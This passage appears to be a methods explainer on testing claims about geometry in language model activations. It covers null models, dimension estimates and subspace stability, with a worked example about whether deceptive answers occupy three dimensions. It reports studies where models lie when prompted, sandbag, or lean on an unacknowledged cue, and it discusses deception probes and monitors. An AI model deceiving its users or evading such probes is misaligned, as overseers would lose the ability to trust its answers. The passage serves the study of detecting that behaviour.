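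*Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, here of 300 numbers. The null data came from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors. With 2,000 words, the maximum-likelihood estimator gave 26 to 27 dimensions for the real embeddings and 61 to 71 for the null data. The null data filled all 300 dimensions, so these estimates aren't reliable counts, but the gap between them shows that the covariance doesn't explain the lower estimate for the real embeddings.

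Researchers had also interpreted a low value of one distance-based ratio as a sign that data are tree-like, but the null data gave nearly the same value, so a low value isn't good evidence of that. When Quigley retrained embeddings on text with its words shuffled, the embeddings kept at most 13% of the gap in dimension, so the gap depends mostly on which words occur together. In one type of embedding, however, shuffled text reproduced 91% of an apparent excess in curvature.

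### Four comparisons for activations

Language models allow several kinds of null model, and each rules out a different explanation.

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The method finds as much with arbitrary labels | Something else differs between the labelled groups |
| Prompts matched for length, topic and vocabulary | These surface differences produce the result | A difference that nobody matched produces it |
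| Random directions of equal norm | Any change of this size has the same effect | Many directions in the real data have the same effect |
| An untrained copy of the model | The architecture and the input words are enough | Training matters, but for an unrelated reason |

Random directions are the weakest control. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) found that removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%, about what chance predicts. Comparing layers of similar depth was more informative. Henry had proposed that a concept's direction settles at a particular layer, which would make that layer the best place to intervene. Intervening there beat the standard choice of layer in 69% of cases, but beat other layers of similar depth in only 53%, no better than chance.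 In the revised paper, Henry therefore attributes the advantage to depth.

A random direction can also have an effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), adding one at the two highest strengths lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The direction under study had a much larger effect, so the finding still held, but comparing it only with an unsteered model would have given the wrong size for that effect. Testing many random directions would show how much their effects vary.

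A direction fitted to shuffled labels can reveal a problem that random directions miss. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The cue often changed the model's answer, and the experiment tested whether the model used the cue again when explaining that answer. In one model, a direction that predicted the cue accurately (R² = 0.95) affected the explanation more than a random direction matched for geometry. But a direction fitted to shuffled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh concluded that the experiment had not shown that the model used the cue in its explanation.

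Some claims pass all these tests. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. The learned directions worked substantially better than random directions of equal norm and directions from shuffled labels. They also worked better than directions chosen to disturb the model's other predictions by the same amount.

Untrained models are a useful check on probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper shows that a probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a BERT model with random weights. The probe can do this because random weights still pass on information about which words the text contains.

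Sparse autoencoders are often scored by having another language model describe each feature and predict when it will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) made the same comparison and found similar scores for trained and randomised models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

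Matched prompts are the hardest control to build, because researchers have to think of the confounders first. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) built separate test sets for three of them: how likely the text is, whether the model is playing a persona, and whether it is following an instruction.

### Checking the number three

Suppose a paper reports that deceptive answers occupy three dimensions at layer 20, based on 200 prompts. Each prompt asks a question that the model has already answered correctly. The researchers run each prompt twice, with and without an added sentence that gives the model a reason to lie. They keep the prompts for which the model lies only with the added sentence. They take the last-token state just before each answer and subtract the honest state from the deceptive one. This gives 200 difference vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

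Testing a claim about dimension starts with defining dimension. Here, "three dimensions" means that the participation ratio of these differences, corrected for sample size, is 3.0. The researchers don't subtract the mean, because the average shift is part of how deception changes the activations. Another definition could give a very different number. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a probe for deception, removed its direction and repeated the process until probes no longer worked. Their counts ranged from 20 directions in one model to nearly 100 in others.

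The claim is doubtful if a small change to the definition of dimension changes the answer. In the example of the 55 harmfulness probes, subtracting the mean greatly raised the participation ratio. A similar rise here, say from 3 to 12, would refute the claim.

The next step is to simulate sets of 200 differences with a known dimension, as Altan and colleagues did for neural recordings. The simulated eigenvalues should fall off like the real ones, because different spectra can have almost the same participation ratio. Three equal eigenvalues give a ratio of 3, and ten eigenvalues that each equal half the previous one give a ratio within 0.01 of 3. If the real spectrum looks like the second case, the participation ratio is correct but the claim that there are three dimensions is wrong.

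The researchers should then plot the estimate against the number of prompts. For three equal Gaussian dimensions, the uncorrected ratio should rise only from about 2.7 with 25 prompts to 2.95 with 200, so 200 independent prompts are plenty for a dimension this low. Random subsets can't show whether the prompts cover enough kinds of deception, so the researchers could also add one topic at a time. If the corrected estimate rises with every new topic and reaches 3 only at the last one, it would probably keep rising with more topics.

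Paraphrases test whether the dimensions come from the wording. Suppose the researchers used three stock sentences to give the model a reason to lie, and each shifts the activations equally far in its own perpendicular direction. The participation ratio would be 3 even if the model represented all the lies identically. Adding two more such sentences would raise it to 5, which would refute the claim. This concern is realistic because in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in how well deception probes performed, compared with 2.5% for the training data.

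A different kind of estimator, such as TwoNN, can reveal curvature or many small dimensions. If the differences fill a flat three-dimensional region, TwoNN should also give about 3, with a standard error of about 0.2 for 200 points. An estimate near 1 would suggest that the differences lie along a curve and depend on a single variable, such as the strength of the reason to lie. An estimate of 12 would suggest noise or many directions with little variance. In either case, the claim of three dimensions would need to change.

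Shuffling labels doesn't give a useful null model under this definition, because swapping "deceptive" and "honest" within a pair only reverses the sign of the difference and leaves every eigenvalue the same. A better control replaces the reason to lie with a sentence of similar length and vocabulary that gives a reason to be accurate. If these pairs also produce three dimensions along the same directions, the result reflects the added sentence rather than deception. If an untrained copy of the model gives the same result, the input words and the architecture are enough to explain it.

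A Gaussian null fitted to 200 differences can vary along at most 200 of the 4,096 directions. Quigley warns that such a null can bias the comparison, and that the usual correction spreads the null data too evenly across directions. Researchers should first check that the test finds nothing in artificial data that has no structure beyond its covariance.

### Three dimensions, but which three?

The number of dimensions can be certain even when the subspace they span is not. Suppose the differences vary along four perpendicular directions, with variances of 8, 5, 2 and 2. The participation ratio is 17²/97, or 2.98, and the three largest components hold 88% of the variance. But the third and fourth directions have equal variance, so sampling error determines which of them, or which mixture of them, becomes the third component. Two random halves of the prompts could both have a participation ratio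 of about 3 but give different three-dimensional subspaces.

Principal angles measure this difference. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of a matrix A are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of B are the same for the other, then the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of these angles.

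If one half of the prompts selects the third direction and the other half selects the fourth, the angles between the two resulting subspaces are close to 0°, 0° and 90°. The subspaces share a plane, so the data support two specific directions but not a specific third. A monitor built from one half could miss variation that a monitor built from the other half would catch.

A single summary number can hide an unstable direction. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) measures stability as 1 minus the average sine of the principal angles. Angles of 0°, 0° and 90°, which would mean that two directions are perfectly stable and the third is not stable at all, score 0.67. Three angles of 19.5° get the same score, though they would mean that all three directions are fairly stable. Reporting every angle, over many random splits, is better.

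The angles also need a baseline. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two ten-dimensional subspaces, one for how well calibrated a model is and one for the confidence it states. The average angle was between 76.0° and 79.6°, depending on the layer. Random subspaces averaged 79.1°, so these angles are little evidence of overlap.

Even a random baseline can be too lenient if the activations occupy only a few dimensions, because directions in a small space often partly align by chance. In ten dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.3, an angle of roughly 72°. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) therefore builds its baseline from the data. It measures the angle between a direction for the payoff incentive in a game and one for the model's choice, then gets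 the baseline by shuffling which game goes with which activations. In three models, the real angle was smaller than the baseline only in later layers. In a fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the main analysis found no sustained alignment beyond the baseline.

Splitting the data in half also helps test a claim that two subspaces differ, because unstable estimates would differ even if the subspaces were the same. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) compared the subspaces that control a model's safety judgments with those that control its actions. Two estimates of the same kind of subspace, from separate halves of the data, overlapped much more than a judgment subspace and an action subspace did, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the difference.

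Some studies test stability with bootstrap samples, which are drawn with replacement from the original prompts. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) found that subspaces for categories of prompts remained stable across these samples, though individual components may rotate within them. This rotation is harmless if a monitor uses the whole subspace. But bootstrap samples share many prompts, so subspaces estimated from them tend to agree more than those estimated from separate halves of the prompts.

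For the claim about deception, the third angle tests whether a third direction is reproducible. If the first two angles are small but the third stays near the shuffled baseline, the researchers have found only two reproducible directions. Splitting the data by topic is a stricter test than splitting it at random, because both halves of a random split contain the same topics.

### Another source and an intervention

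The researchers can now fix the three directions and test them on prompts that someone else wrote for another purpose. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses this design. It trains probes on role-playing and tests them on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Three random directions would capture about 0.07% of the squared length of the new differences, so capturing more than that is weak evidence for the claim. The useful comparison is with three directions from the control pairs that gave a reason to be accurate. If those capture just as much, the claim doesn't extend beyond the original prompts.

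Finally, the researchers can remove these directions from the model's activations. If the model uses them to lie, it should then lie less often without getting worse at answering questions in general. The effect should also be larger than that of removing the directions found with the control pairs. The two removals must change the activations by similar amounts, since removing a direction along which the activations hardly vary has almost no effect.

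Adding a direction is a separate test, and *Rift* (2026) shows how it can fail. In a small Qwen model, adding a direction that separated lies from honest answers didn't produce a specific false answer to any of eight questions, at any layer or strength, and subtracting it didn't restore true answers. Eight questions is a small sample, but a similar result for the three directions would count against the claim that they control lying, though they might still help detect it.

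If the activations associated with deception have a participation ratio of 3, but removing one direction reduces lying as much as removing all three, then one dimension is enough to control the behavior.
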